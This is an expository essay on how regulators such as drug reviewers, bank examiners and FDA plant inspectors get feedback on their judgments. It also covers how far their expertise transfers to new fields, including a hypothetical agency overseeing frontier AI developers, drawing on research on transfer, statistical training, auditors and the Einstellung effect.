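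Regulators can occasionally check a decision to withhold approval against what happened in a country that allowed the product. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide and asked its American distributor for more evidence of safety. Doctors in West Germany and Britain were already prescribing it, and within two years it was clear that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Kelsey would not have learned that she was right if other countries had not allowed the drug to be sold.

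### Decisions that change the outcome

Bank examiners can see what happens to a bank after they examine it, because it almost always stays open, whatever they think of it. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an advantage of studying examiners rather than parole judges, since nobody can observe whether a prisoner who stays in prison would have committed another crime. The difficulty is that an examiner's rating changes what the bank does next.

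American examiners give each bank an overall CAMELS rating (for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk) from 1, the best, to 5, the worst. Banks rated 3 or worse face much stricter supervision. Examiners rotate among the smaller and medium-sized banks in a region, so whether a bank gets a harsh or lenient examiner is largely luck. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues used this variation to separate the effect of a rating from the condition of the bank. They estimate that a rating one point worse, due only to the examiner, raises a bank's capital ratio within a year by 24 percent of the median and sharply slows its lending growth. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, found smaller effects in the same direction. When a rating was one grade tougher than public data predicted, the bank's assets fell by 5.9 percent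 and its capital ratios rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

When an examiner gives a bank a 4, the second-worst rating, and the bank recovers, the examiner can't easily tell whether the bank was in danger until the rating forced it to raise capital or was never in danger at all. Seeing more such banks will not alone settle the question.

A prediction of failure can also help cause the failure. According to Correia and colleagues, banks typically fail because supervisors decide to close them. Supervisors base that decision on the equity recorded in the bank's accounts, which examiners can lower by making troubled banks recognize their losses. During the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that happened to get a stricter supervisor was 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, when the average chance of failure was 3.4 percent. But many of these banks had already made ruinous loans, and closing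 them about a year sooner reduced the cost to the deposit insurance fund, so a bank failure can be a sign of good supervision.

### What comes back in aviation, drugs and banking

Aviation regulators probably get the best feedback of the three groups. Crashes are rare, but when one happens in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates it and publishes its findings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics also report near misses to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration waives some penalties for people who report their own unintentional violations. Near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes, so reports of them partly make up for the rarity of crashes. Because the reports are voluntary, a rise in their number can mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become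 more willing to report.

Drug reviewers get unusually good evidence before they decide, because in a randomized trial chance determines who takes the drug. But the trial is evidence about the drug, not about the reviewers' own judgment. Feedback on their judgment comes after approval, mostly in voluntary reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. These reports are much better at revealing a rare and striking injury, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young adult, than a modest increase in a common condition. Many people in their sixties have heart attacks without taking any drug, so no single doctor could have noticed that Vioxx increased the risk.

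Bank examiners see few failures, but they examine the same banks often. Correia and colleagues found that an examination begins on average 415 days after the previous one, and 177 days after it when the bank is within a year of failing. At each visit, examiners can see how the loans that worried the last examiner have performed, which gives them feedback much sooner than waiting for a bank to fail.

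In all three fields, the agency may learn something that the individual regulator never hears. An accident report can lead an agency to rewrite its rules without anyone telling the engineer who approved the part twelve years earlier. Where banks rotate among examiners, a different examiner usually makes the next visit. An agency with a good safety record may therefore employ experts whose own judgment has rarely been corrected, and their skill may lie partly in the rules and checklists they leave behind when they change jobs.

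### How far ahead bank examiners can see

Researchers have measured bank examiners' performance in unusual detail because examiners record their judgments as numerical ratings. The ratings predict failure accurately over short periods. Correia and colleagues report that banks within a year of failure had an average rating of 4.5, against 1.8 for banks that survived, and that only 7 percent of the failing banks still had a 1 or a 2. When a bank that will fail within a year is compared with one that will not, both chosen at random, the failing bank has the worse rating about 96 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Some of this accuracy comes from the supervisors' own power to close banks.

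Even a rating this accurate produces many apparent false alarms. The same researchers calculate that the ratings can identify close to 90 percent of the banks about to fail while wrongly flagging about 5 percent of the others. Suppose 20 of 5,000 banks will fail within the year. The ratings would flag 18 of them, along with about 250 banks that survive. An examiner who sees 14 flagged banks survive for every one that fails could easily conclude that the warning is worthless.

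Examiners are worse at predicting bank failures further ahead. Over longer periods, their ratings were less accurate than simple financial measures that anyone could calculate from the banks' public reports. Banks that failed had a rating of 1 or 2 about half the time in the five years before they failed.

A rating also goes out of date. Of 9,880 banks that held ratings at the end of 1987, 244 failed between April 1988 and March 1990. Cole and Gunther compared how well these failures were predicted by the ratings and by a statistical model that used seven figures from the banks' public accounts, including equity, overdue loans and income. The ratings did better only if they came from an examination no more than two quarters old. The published version of the study, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), reports that the information in a rating deteriorates noticeably from the second or third quarter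 after the examination.

Hirtle and Lopez (1999) estimate that examiners' information remains useful for much longer, six to twelve quarters. As Lopez (1999) explains in *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?*, they tested whether adding a bank's previous rating to its latest accounts made the next rating easier to predict. Cole and Gunther had used a harder test, which was whether the old rating alone could outperform the accounts. An old rating can fail that test and still contain information that the accounts lack, such as an examiner's view of how carefully the bank chooses its borrowers. Hirtle and Lopez's estimate may also overstate the value of examiners' information, because they tested one rating against a later rating rather than against what happened to the bank. One rating can predict the next very well because both examiners share the same mistaken belief.

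Examiners' knowledge goes out of date fastest when they need it most. It stayed useful for only three to six quarters for weak banks, whatever the state of the industry, and for healthier banks it went out of date sooner when the industry was under stress.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was one of the rare banks to collapse without a very bad rating. It was effectively insolvent by late September 2022, according to an estimate cited in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). The post describes the bank's examiners as confused and indecisive about changing its rating. Correia and colleagues give that rating as 2, but Agarwal, Morais and colleagues give it as 3, because the bank got a 3 for management and a 2 on every other component. If Agarwal, Morais and colleagues are right, the examiners distrusted the managers but were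 satisfied with the bank's liquidity and exposure to market risk. Yet the bank was destroyed by a fall in the value of its bonds and a run by its depositors.

The examiners' experience may have prepared them badly for such a bank. In Correia and colleagues' data, the typical failing bank gradually loses money on bad loans over about five years, and depositors very rarely withdraw their money suddenly before supervisors decide to close it. Examiners had plenty of practice with slow decline but almost none with a two-day run. An AI agency that recruits bank examiners can expect them to be well trained to recognize distress that has already begun, but has less reason to trust their forecasts of sudden or distant failures.

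### Different examiners, different ratings

A bank's rating also depends on who examines it. Under a 1994 rule, federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. The law sets the timing, so neither group should systematically visit when the banks are in worse condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two groups gave the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed part of the effect by upgrading more often. The two groups differed most on management, the component of the rating that leaves the most room for opinion.

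The state examiners' leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures, and a wider gap between the two groups' ratings of a bank made that bank more likely to fail later. But the leniency had causes besides any lack of skill. State examiners were softer where local unemployment was high, presumably because a crackdown would have reduced lending, and where their agencies were short of money and trained staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. How strict an examiner is may therefore depend as much on the agency as on the person.

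Examiners within the same system disagree too. *Noisy Experts?* studies noise, the unwanted variation between judges who face the same case, in 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. In simulations, a healthy bank that deserved a 2 had a 4.2 percent chance at each examination of receiving a 3 or worse because of which examiner it got, and a 5 percent chance of receiving a 1, which would mean too little supervision. Over ten examinations by different examiners, a bank that deserved a 2 each time would have about a one in three chance of at least one undeserved 3.

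Much of the disagreement came from how examiners weighted the components, so two examiners who agreed on all six could still reach different overall ratings. On average, examiners gave management about half the total weight, although it is the most subjective of the six and depends heavily on face-to-face meetings.

Despite the noise, the examiners' discretion was useful. The part of a rating that public data could not explain predicted how the bank's existing loans would perform in the near future. The researchers looked at loans made before the examination because a new rating could hardly affect them. Examiners' ratings also predicted better than a simple formula based on the bank's financial data, unlike the clinicians' judgments in Goldberg's study. This is probably because examiners also read loan files and question managers, whereas Goldberg's clinicians used the same test scores as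 the formulas. Beyhaghi and colleagues find that public information explains about 70 percent of the variation in ratings, and that examiners depart further from it when they visit the bank in person. That departure will reflect both knowledge and noise.

The examiners' advantage over formulas has limits. In *Weighted Noise*, a later version of the same paper, machine-learning models beat the ratings at narrowly defined forecasts. The examiners who departed most from the predicted ratings were no better than their colleagues at foreseeing trouble. Combining the examiners' own component ratings with fixed weights also predicted loan performance better than their overall ratings did. The examiners were evidently better at gathering and judging evidence than at combining it.

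Supervisors' standards also change over time. *Do supervisory rating standards change over time?* (Krainer and Lopez, 2009) examines ratings of companies that own banks from 1987 to 2004. Supervisors seem to have been stricter between 1989 and 1992, when many banks were in distress, and less strict afterwards. An examiner's idea of a satisfactory bank may partly depend on when they learned the job.

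### Inspectors who return to the same plant

The bank studies cannot show whether an individual regulator improves by getting to know a particular firm. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied this question among FDA investigators who inspect medical device factories. They had data from 2,244 plants, covering 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls between 2000 and 2006. Recalls are a useful test because they happen after the inspection and outside the investigator's control. The number of violations an investigator finds would be a poor test because, as Ball points out (reported in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*), a falling number may simply mean that the plant has improved. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, since manufacturers start most of them voluntarily, and a conscientious firm may recall a product that a careless one would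 leave on sale.

Across all visits, investigators' findings predicted recalls. A plant whose report called for no action had a risk of recall about a third lower than one whose report called for official action, the most serious result. But the findings became unreliable as the same investigator returned to a plant. The risk of a recall also rose with each return, whatever the report said. Compared with the risk after an investigator's first visit, it was 21 percent higher after the second and 57 percent higher after the third. The third-visit figure is less certain because the data include only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

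According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball suspects that investigators become complacent, so one who found a plant in good order last year may look less carefully this year. In INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), Siemsen suggests that the plant's managers get to know the investigator and let their standards slip. Another possibility is that neither the investigators nor the managers changed, and the FDA tends to send the same investigators back to plants that were riskier to begin with.

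The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* includes some checks on these explanations. Neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection results predicted whether the same investigator would return, which counts against the idea that the FDA was sending investigators back to problem plants. Plants making the devices that need the strictest approval did get more repeat visits, but the main analysis controls for device type. The result also held when the researchers compared investigators only with themselves, so it is not due to weaker investigators making more of the repeat visits.

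The most informative check compares back-to-back returns, in which the investigator had also made the previous inspection (1,147 cases), with interrupted returns, in which somebody else had inspected the plant in between (423 cases). The risk of a recall rose by about 21 percent with each back-to-back return but fell by about 40 percent with each interrupted one. If the FDA were merely sending familiar investigators to risky plants, recalls should have risen with both kinds of return. Familiarity therefore seems to do harm mainly when no colleague has inspected the plant in between, and knowing the plant may even help an investigator who returns after a colleague's visit.

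It is harder to tell whether the investigator became complacent or the plant let its standards slip. If the plant's standards had slipped and the investigator had stayed alert, the investigator should have reported more serious problems on later visits. The appendix shows no such increase, which suggests that investigators were missing something, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest increase. Both explanations can also be true, since managers have more reason to relax when they notice that the investigator is checking less thoroughly.

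Ball and colleagues propose that the FDA either rotate its investigators so that nobody inspects the same plant twice, or schedule visits so that nobody inspects a plant twice in a row. According to INFORMS, full rotation could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. This projection from past data assumes that familiarity causes the additional recalls, which only a trial could confirm. The results for interrupted visits favor the second option, because it would keep the investigator's knowledge of the plant while also having someone else inspect it.

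When rotation keeps investigators from returning to a plant, they lose one of the few ways to see how their earlier judgments turned out. An agency could replace that feedback by sending investigators the later findings and recalls for every plant they have inspected, including those they passed without comment.

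## When skill learned in one field works in another

An investigator who hears about later recalls at every plant can become good at judging device factories. If that investigator moves to an agency that inspects slaughterhouses, only some of the skill will still help. Transfer is psychologists' term for applying earlier learning to a new task. Near transfer means applying a skill to a similar task, such as driving a different car. Far transfer means applying it to a task that has little in common with the one where it was learned. *Cognitive training*, by Gobet and Sala, gives the example of studying algebra to get better at Chinese.

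The review *Transfer* treats near and far transfer as the ends of a continuum. Using plant biochemistry to think about biodiversity is fairly near, for instance, while using it to think about climate policy is much farther. Most moves between regulatory jobs fall somewhere between the two ends.

### How far a drug reviewer has to move

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that researchers had disagreed about far transfer for a century partly because they were comparing different things. They proposed nine dimensions for describing any case of transfer, three for content (what the person learned and what using it requires) and six for context. The more the new context differs from the old one, the farther the transfer.

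The table applies the dimensions to a drug reviewer who starts reviewing frontier models. The placements are inferences from what the two jobs involve.

| Dimension | Question | Drug reviewer moving to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Is it a fixed procedure or a general principle? | Both: rerunning a trial analysis is a procedure, and looking for results that the applicant left out is a principle |
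| Performance change | Does improvement mean more speed, more accuracy or a better approach? | Probably a better approach at first |
| Memory demands | Must the person notice unprompted that the skill applies? | Yes, unless a checklist prompts them |
| Knowledge domain | How close are the subjects? | Far in medicine and computing, near in statistics |
| Physical context | Is the workplace similar? | Near in an agency's office, farther inside a developer's |
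| Temporal context | How long ago did the person learn the skill? | Near for someone who moves directly |
| Functional context | Does the work serve the same purpose? | Near: both jobs help decide whether a product is safe enough to release |
| Social context | Does the person work alone or with others? | Near: a team of reviewers deals with a company |
| Modality | What form does the material take? | Near for written reports, far for live tests of a model |

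Most of the context is similar, so a reviewer's move to AI oversight can look like a small change. But the knowledge domain is very different, and the reviewer learned what particular signs mean in the old one. Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to look for a single figure for how well far transfer works, and their dimensions can't be added up to give the odds of success.

A familiar setting can mislead experts. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes fields that share vocabulary, concepts and professional settings but differ in their causes and feedback. Experts who move between such fields see enough resemblance to keep reasoning as they did before, although that reasoning no longer holds.

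A shared subject does not guarantee near transfer either. *Transfer* compares two experiments in which students answered quiz questions to strengthen their memory of what they had read. In one, they applied facts about bats' wings to the design of aircraft, whose wings do the same job. In the other, they failed to transfer what they had learned about one idea to another that merely appeared near it, in the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution.

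*Brief Strategy Training in Aging* lists three conditions under which Barnett and Ceci expect transfer to be most likely: the person applies a general principle to a specific task, the old and new tasks make similar demands, and using the skill puts little demand on memory. A drug reviewer who knows to account for every patient who started a trial, and has a checklist for doing the same with every test run of a model, would meet all three.

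### Tasks that share parts

Around 1900 many educators believed that learning Latin strengthened the mind in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this kind of claim in experiments that Bransford and Schwartz recount in *Rethinking Transfer*. In one, people practiced estimating the areas of rectangles and received feedback, but this helped them very little when they then estimated the areas of circles and triangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded in 1901 that there is no general ability to estimate area. They theorized that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

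Later research on computer skills supports the theory. The National Academies describe a study of people who learned one text-editing program and then another. The researchers predicted that the more of the second program's rules people already knew from the first, the more time they would save on it. The data strongly supported this prediction.

Only some elements of a regulator's skill carry over to other fields. A drug reviewer may notice that the number of patients changes between two tables, and may also know which liver test results are alarming. Noticing changed totals is useful in every industry, but the knowledge of liver tests is useless outside medicine, even if it took years to learn.

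The theory also suggests that intuition will be harder to transfer than explicit knowledge. Chess masters recognize tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, according to Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, but this knowledge is too specific to be of much use elsewhere. If a bank examiner's sense that something is wrong similarly depends on remembering many banks, it will be of little use at an AI developer. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, cite evidence that experts perform significantly worse even when they move from their field to one of its subfields.

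### Problems that share a structure

Two problems can have the same solution even if they look nothing alike. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. Some participants had first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were mined so that a large force would set off the explosives but a small group could pass. The general divided the army into small groups, which arrived by different roads at the same time. The doctor can likewise aim many weak rays at the tumor from different directions.

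When the researchers mentioned that the story might contain a hint, 76 percent of those who had read it found this solution, according to a summary by Davies (2003). In typical experiments of this k, only about 30 percent of people who have read the story find the solution when nobody mentions a connection, and about 10 percent find it without reading any story. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint made a significant difference.

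Researchers compare people with and without a hint because, if the hint improves performance, part of the difficulty lies in retrieving the earlier case from memory (Novick and Holyoak, 1991). Many of Gick and Holyoak's readers did not think to use a story they had read a few minutes earlier, even though they knew everything they needed. A regulator has to recall cases from years ago, in a different industry, with nobody to say which one is relevant.

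Thinking of the right case may still not be enough. In one version of the story, the general learns that a single road is unguarded and sends the army down it. A participant who had read this version correctly matched the fortress to the tumor and the roads to the healthy tissue, but gave up because she thought any route into the body would go through tissue. She understood the analogy but did not think of the esophagus, the open passage to the stomach that the researchers had in mind. An experienced regulator may likewise see that an AI developer must have some equivalent of a factory's discarded test samples, but not know where the company would keep it.

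People can get better at noticing shared structure. *Transfer* describes further experiments by Gick and Holyoak, from 1983, in which students improved after seeing several examples that looked different but shared the same underlying principle. Stating the principle, drawing a diagram of it or having students summarize it did not help. This gives some reason to expect more from a regulator who has worked in two industries than from one with the same number of years in a single industry, although nobody seems to have tested this with regulators.

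Expertise helps people see structure within their own field. The same review cites a 1981 study in which experts sorted physics problems by the principle that solved them, while novices focused on surface features. In a newer study by Menendez, discussed in The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, learners' own sense of which things are alike predicted whether they transferred what they knew. A newcomer to AI may therefore miss a parallel that is obvious to someone who knows both fields.

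### Whether hard work trains the mind in general

Many people still believe that demanding work improves the mind as a whole, an idea Thorndike and Woodworth disputed. They rely on it when they argue that a distinguished career in one field has given someone good judgment in all of them. Researchers have tested the idea most thoroughly on chess, music and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

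Sala and Gobet combined the experiments on children and young adolescents to measure effects on general abilities such as intelligence and on school subjects such as mathematics. Some experiments compared the trained children with a passive control group, which did nothing special, and others with an active control group, which did a different new activity. An active control group is better because children may improve just from the excitement of a new activity or the expectation that it will help. The table shows the average advantage of the trained children in standard deviations.

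| Training | All experiments | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

An advantage of 0.25 standard deviations would lift an average child to about the 60th percentile, and an advantage of 0.03 to about the 51st. With a good control group, then, the far-transfer benefits of music and memory training nearly disappear. Memory training did produce near transfer, improving children's performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations even against active control groups. The evidence for chess is weaker because it comes from a single study.

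Sala and Gobet published a further analysis of music training in 2020. Bigand and Tillmann challenged it in *Near and far transfer*, using the same data. They found that the analysis had left out tests close to what the music students had learned but kept tests close to what the control groups had learned, which put music at a disadvantage. Their own calculation gave a significant benefit of 0.234 standard deviations, and they suggest that music may be a special case. If they are right, far transfer from music is real but small. It would move an average student to about the 59th percentile, which would be a weak basis for appointing anyone to a job.

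Sala and colleagues had already combined the results of earlier meta-analyses in 2019. Their data covered nearly 22,000 participants, including adults and older people, and added video games and games that combine mental tasks with exercise. After they adjusted for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far transfer was zero in every age group. Au and colleagues dispute the importance of the type of control group, because they found no meaningful difference between active and passive controls. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer.

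Chess players nevertheless score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Sala and Gobet attribute this to selection, since able people are more likely to take up chess and to excel at it. Selection could also make regulatory experience seem more portable than it is. If a former drug reviewer does well in an AI agency, it may be because of the same ability that made them a good drug reviewer. The agency would be right to want such a person, but an equally able recruit from outside regulation might do just as well.

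These studies bear only partly on people in mid-career. They tested whether a fairly short course of training improves broad abilities. A regulator has practiced for decades, and an AI agency needs them to do particular tasks, such as finding the gap in a company's evidence, rather than to have become more intelligent. Those tasks may have a good deal in common with their earlier work. It matters less that the studies tested children. Sala and Gobet chose them because their abilities are still developing and so should respond most to training, so a failure with children is discouraging for adults too. The studies are strong evidence against the belief that regulating banks makes someone wise about technology, but they leave open whether someone who can find flaws in a bank's model of loan losses can also find them in a developer's test results.

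### Statistical rules that travel

The best evidence of transfer between unlike subjects comes from teaching statistics. In *The effects of statistical training on thinking about everyday problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. Some participants learned the rule in the abstract, some studied worked examples, and some did both. They then answered questions about everyday life, such as why a traveler who had a superb first meal at a restaurant was disappointed on returning. One meal is a small sample, so after an exceptionally good one the next is likely to be more ordinary. Each kind of training led people to give more statistical answers, and the combination worked best. People improved as much on kinds of problems the examples hadn't covered as on kinds they had.

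The researchers also telephoned students on a statistics course, pretending to conduct a survey about sports. One question was why baseball's best newcomers usually do less well in their second year. Students called at the end of the course were more likely to give a statistical explanation than those called at the beginning. Nobody had told them the survey was connected to the course, so they had applied what they learned without a hint, which most readers of the fortress story failed to do.

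In 1991 Fong and Nisbett studied how long the effect lasts. They taught people statistical reasoning with examples from either sports or ability testing, then tested them on both subjects. Immediately afterwards, people did equally well on the two. Two weeks later they did better on the subject they had trained on, but they still did better on the other than people with no training.

Professional education can have a similar effect. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) followed American graduate students for two years. Students of psychology and medicine got better at applying statistical and methodological rules to everyday problems, while students of law and chemistry improved little or not at all. Psychologists, doctors and drug reviewers all constantly deal with evidence in which cause and chance are mixed. A regulator who has spent a career interpreting statutes may have had much less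 of this practice.

Statistical rules may carry over well because they are general. The law of large numbers applies to meals, patients and loans, and it is easy to see when the number of cases is small enough for the rule to matter. But the rule doesn't help a reviewer judge whether the right cases were counted. *Examining the role of context in statistical literacy outcomes* (2022) warns that students who concentrate on the statistical idea in a problem may stop using what they know about its subject. A drug reviewer could correctly object that a test of an AI model was too small, but overlook that it measured the wrong thing.

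### Auditors on unfamiliar work

Auditors resemble regulators more closely than students do. They examine companies' records, question managers and reach a judgment that other people rely on. Bonner compared auditors who had about two years' experience with auditors who had about six on two tasks. The first, which junior auditors do routinely, was to judge control risk, the chance that a company's own checks will miss a serious error in its accounts. The second, which junior auditors rarely do, was to judge the chance that the auditors' own comparisons, such as this year's sales against expected sales, will miss the error.

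In the first experiment, 66 auditors marked which of 16 items were relevant to one of the tasks. Half the items were relevant. Senior and junior auditors did about equally well on the control risk task. On the less familiar task, the seniors did better at one accounting firm but not at the other, where they accepted many more irrelevant items. The firm whose seniors did well had a form for this judgment, with detailed instructions on which items to consider. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that people learn less from seniority than from guidance and practice on the task itself.

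In the second experiment, another 64 auditors rated the risk in 16 cases, each describing five relevant signs. Bonner used a version of the lens model to measure how closely pairs of auditors agreed on how much weight to give each sign, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Control risk | Risk that the auditors' comparisons miss an error |
|---|---|---|
| Junior auditors | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Senior auditors | 0.74 | 0.74 |

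The juniors agreed much less when the task was new to them, even though it belonged to the same profession and concerned the same kind of company. The seniors' agreement doesn't show that they were right, since they could have shared a mistake. Bonner measured agreement because there is no objective standard for the right weights, and overseers of frontier models face the same difficulty.

Bonner also reviews two earlier studies of whether experienced auditors are better thinkers in general. In one, they were better than novices at judging how common different accounting errors are, but not at judging how common different words are. In the other, they used analogies better than novices when explaining a strange figure in a company's accounts, but did no better on a general test of analogies. Their advantage was limited to auditing, much as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

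These experiments varied the task, but a regulator who moves to AI also changes industry. In *What Do Industry-Specialist Auditors Know?* (1999), Solomon, Shields and Whittington found that auditors who specialize in an industry know more accurately than other auditors how often its unusual figures have innocent causes. An auditor from another industry may therefore treat normal figures as suspicious. The same is probably true of a regulator reading AI test results for the first time, and such false alarms would waste the agency's time and reduce its credibility with developers.

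### Transfer as faster learning

Most of these experiments tested people once, alone and without help. Bransford and Schwartz call this "sequestered problem solving" because the participants, like a jury in isolation, cannot consult books or colleagues, or revise a first attempt. But employers expect new staff to learn after they arrive, and earlier experience may help them learn faster and better.

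Bransford and Schwartz illustrate the point with a study in which fifth graders and college students planned how to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group had studied the subject, and both produced hopeless plans. None of the college students mentioned, for instance, that young eagles can become attached to the humans who feed them. When the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the children asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles and whether today's threats are the same as the original ones. Someone who looked only at the plans would have concluded that the college students' extra years of education had made no difference.

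The study did not follow the students to see whether their good questions led to a good plan. Research on skills comes closer to showing faster learning. When people who knew one text editor learned another, their earlier experience helped much more on the second day than on the first. An agency that tested recruits from other regulators only in their first week could likewise underestimate them.

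Preparing people to learn from an expert is also of little use if no expert then teaches them. In another experiment by Schwartz and Bransford, some students looked for patterns in data from memory experiments, while others summarized a textbook chapter on the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture. The students who had worked with the data were much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. But a third group, which studied the data twice and heard no lecture, did very badly.

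A regulator who has reviewed hundreds of drug applications may know what to ask an AI evaluator and why the answer matters, and so may learn faster than a recruit who has never reviewed anything. This is still a hypothesis, since nobody has compared the two. It also assumes that the agency has people who will answer the questions correctly.

### Three questions for any judgment

Research on transfer can be combined with the conditions for skilled judgment in a short test. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory implies that a skill has nothing to work on if the sign it depends on is missing from the new field. The research on shared structure shows that a resemblance is useful only if the relationship behind it is the same in both fields. And if poor feedback kept the judge from acquiring the skill in the first place, there is nothing to transfer. Before trusting a judgment that someone brings from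 another field, one can therefore ask:

1. Is the cue present in the new field?
2. Does it still predict the outcome there?
3. Did the judge learn it from good feedback?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the judge's experience gives no reason to trust the judgment, though it may still be right, as a newcomer's guess may be. Often nobody will know the answer to the second question, and the judgment is then best treated as a hypothesis to check. The test applies only to judgments people make, so it will miss useful ones that never occur to them, as the fortress did not occur to most readers without a hint. The answers also describe a person's skill on entering the new field, and someone who learns that field may deserve more trust a year later.

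Suppose a bank examiner joins an agency that supervises insurers and visits a company that sells liability insurance to builders. The examiner notices that sales have doubled in two years, which seems worrying, but that the company has hardly any unpaid claims, which seems reassuring.

The worry about growth does well on the test. An insurer's accounts show how fast it is growing, so the cue is present. It probably still predicts trouble, because an insurer can grow quickly by underpricing risks that its competitors avoid, just as a bank can by lending to people other banks refuse. In both cases the losses come later. The examiner can check this against the records of failed insurers. Whether the examiner learned the cue from good feedback depends on their career. An examiner who visited the same banks before and after a recession will have seen what happened to the fast-growing ones, but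 one who worked only during a long boom may have seen nearly all of them prosper.

The examiner finds the low number of unpaid claims reassuring because of a different lesson. At banks, few overdue loans usually mean careful lending, and the examiner may have learned this from excellent feedback over many visits. An insurer's business does not consist of loans, and although unpaid claims look like the nearest equivalent, a low number does not show that the insurer chose its customers carefully. A person injured by a collapsing balcony may sue years after the builder bought the policy, so an insurer that has just doubled its sales will have few claims even if its new customers build badly. An experienced insurance supervisor would instead ask how the company estimates the claims that have not yet arrived.

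## How experience can mislead in a new field

Earlier learning can make someone worse at a new task than they would have been without it, which psychologists call negative transfer. For example, a bank examiner who is reassured by an insurer's low number of unpaid claims is worse off than someone who knows nothing about either business, who would have no opinion and might ask about the number. When a skill merely fails to transfer, an agency can train the regulator like any other recruit, but a regulator whose experience is misleading has something to unlearn and may not know it.

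The psychologist Abraham Luchins produced the effect in 1942 with a few minutes of practice. People learned a method of measuring out water with jugs and used it on five problems. The next two problems could also be solved by a shorter method, but more than 80 percent of people kept using the one they had learned. On a later problem that only the shorter method could solve, 64 percent of those who had practiced the long method failed, compared with 5 percent of people who had not practiced it.

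### A familiar solution hides a better one

Luchins's participants had only picked up a habit. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the same effect in 34 strong chess players. They asked each player for the shortest win in a position with two. One was a five-move sequence that young players routinely learn, and the other was less familiar but took three moves. All the players saw the familiar win first, then looked for a shorter one. Those who didn't find it tried again with one bishop moved, which made the familiar win impossible. Weaker players saw only this second version.

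| Players | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (strong club players) | not compared | 63% |
| Class B | not compared | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | not compared | 0% |

All the experts who missed the short win found it once the familiar win was removed, so they were capable of finding it. Seeing the familiar win lowered their performance by about three standard deviations of skill. When it was available, candidate masters did no better than average players did on the version without it, although an average player has almost no chance of beating a candidate master.

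The researchers showed both solutions to 12 other experts, who badly underestimated the effect. On average, they predicted that 74 percent of masters would find the shorter solution, but only 18 percent did.

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports a later experiment that recorded where candidate masters looked on the chessboard. The players said they were searching for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar win. Telling such people to keep an open mind may achieve little, because they believe they already do.

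Warning signs can mislead experts in the same way as familiar solutions. In another of the 2008 experiments, 12 specialists in one chess opening saw three positions in turn. A standard plan worked in the first. In the second it failed because a bishop stood on a different square, and all 12 players recognized this. In the third the bishop was still on that square, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the other seven players did, mostly because they considered the plan and dismissed it. A regulator can likewise keep relying on a red flag after the circumstances that made it useful have changed.

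*Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997) tested whether knowledge of one subject can get in the way of a task outside it. Twenty-four students tried to find a word that forms a phrase with each of three others, as "cheese" does with "blue," "knife" and "cottage." Some puzzles were meant to mislead people who knew baseball. Given "plate," "broken" and "shot," they tended to think of "home," because of home plate, but the answer was "glass." Students who knew a lot about baseball solved 15 percent of the misleading puzzles, while the others solved 40 percent. Both groups solved half of the ordinary puzzles.

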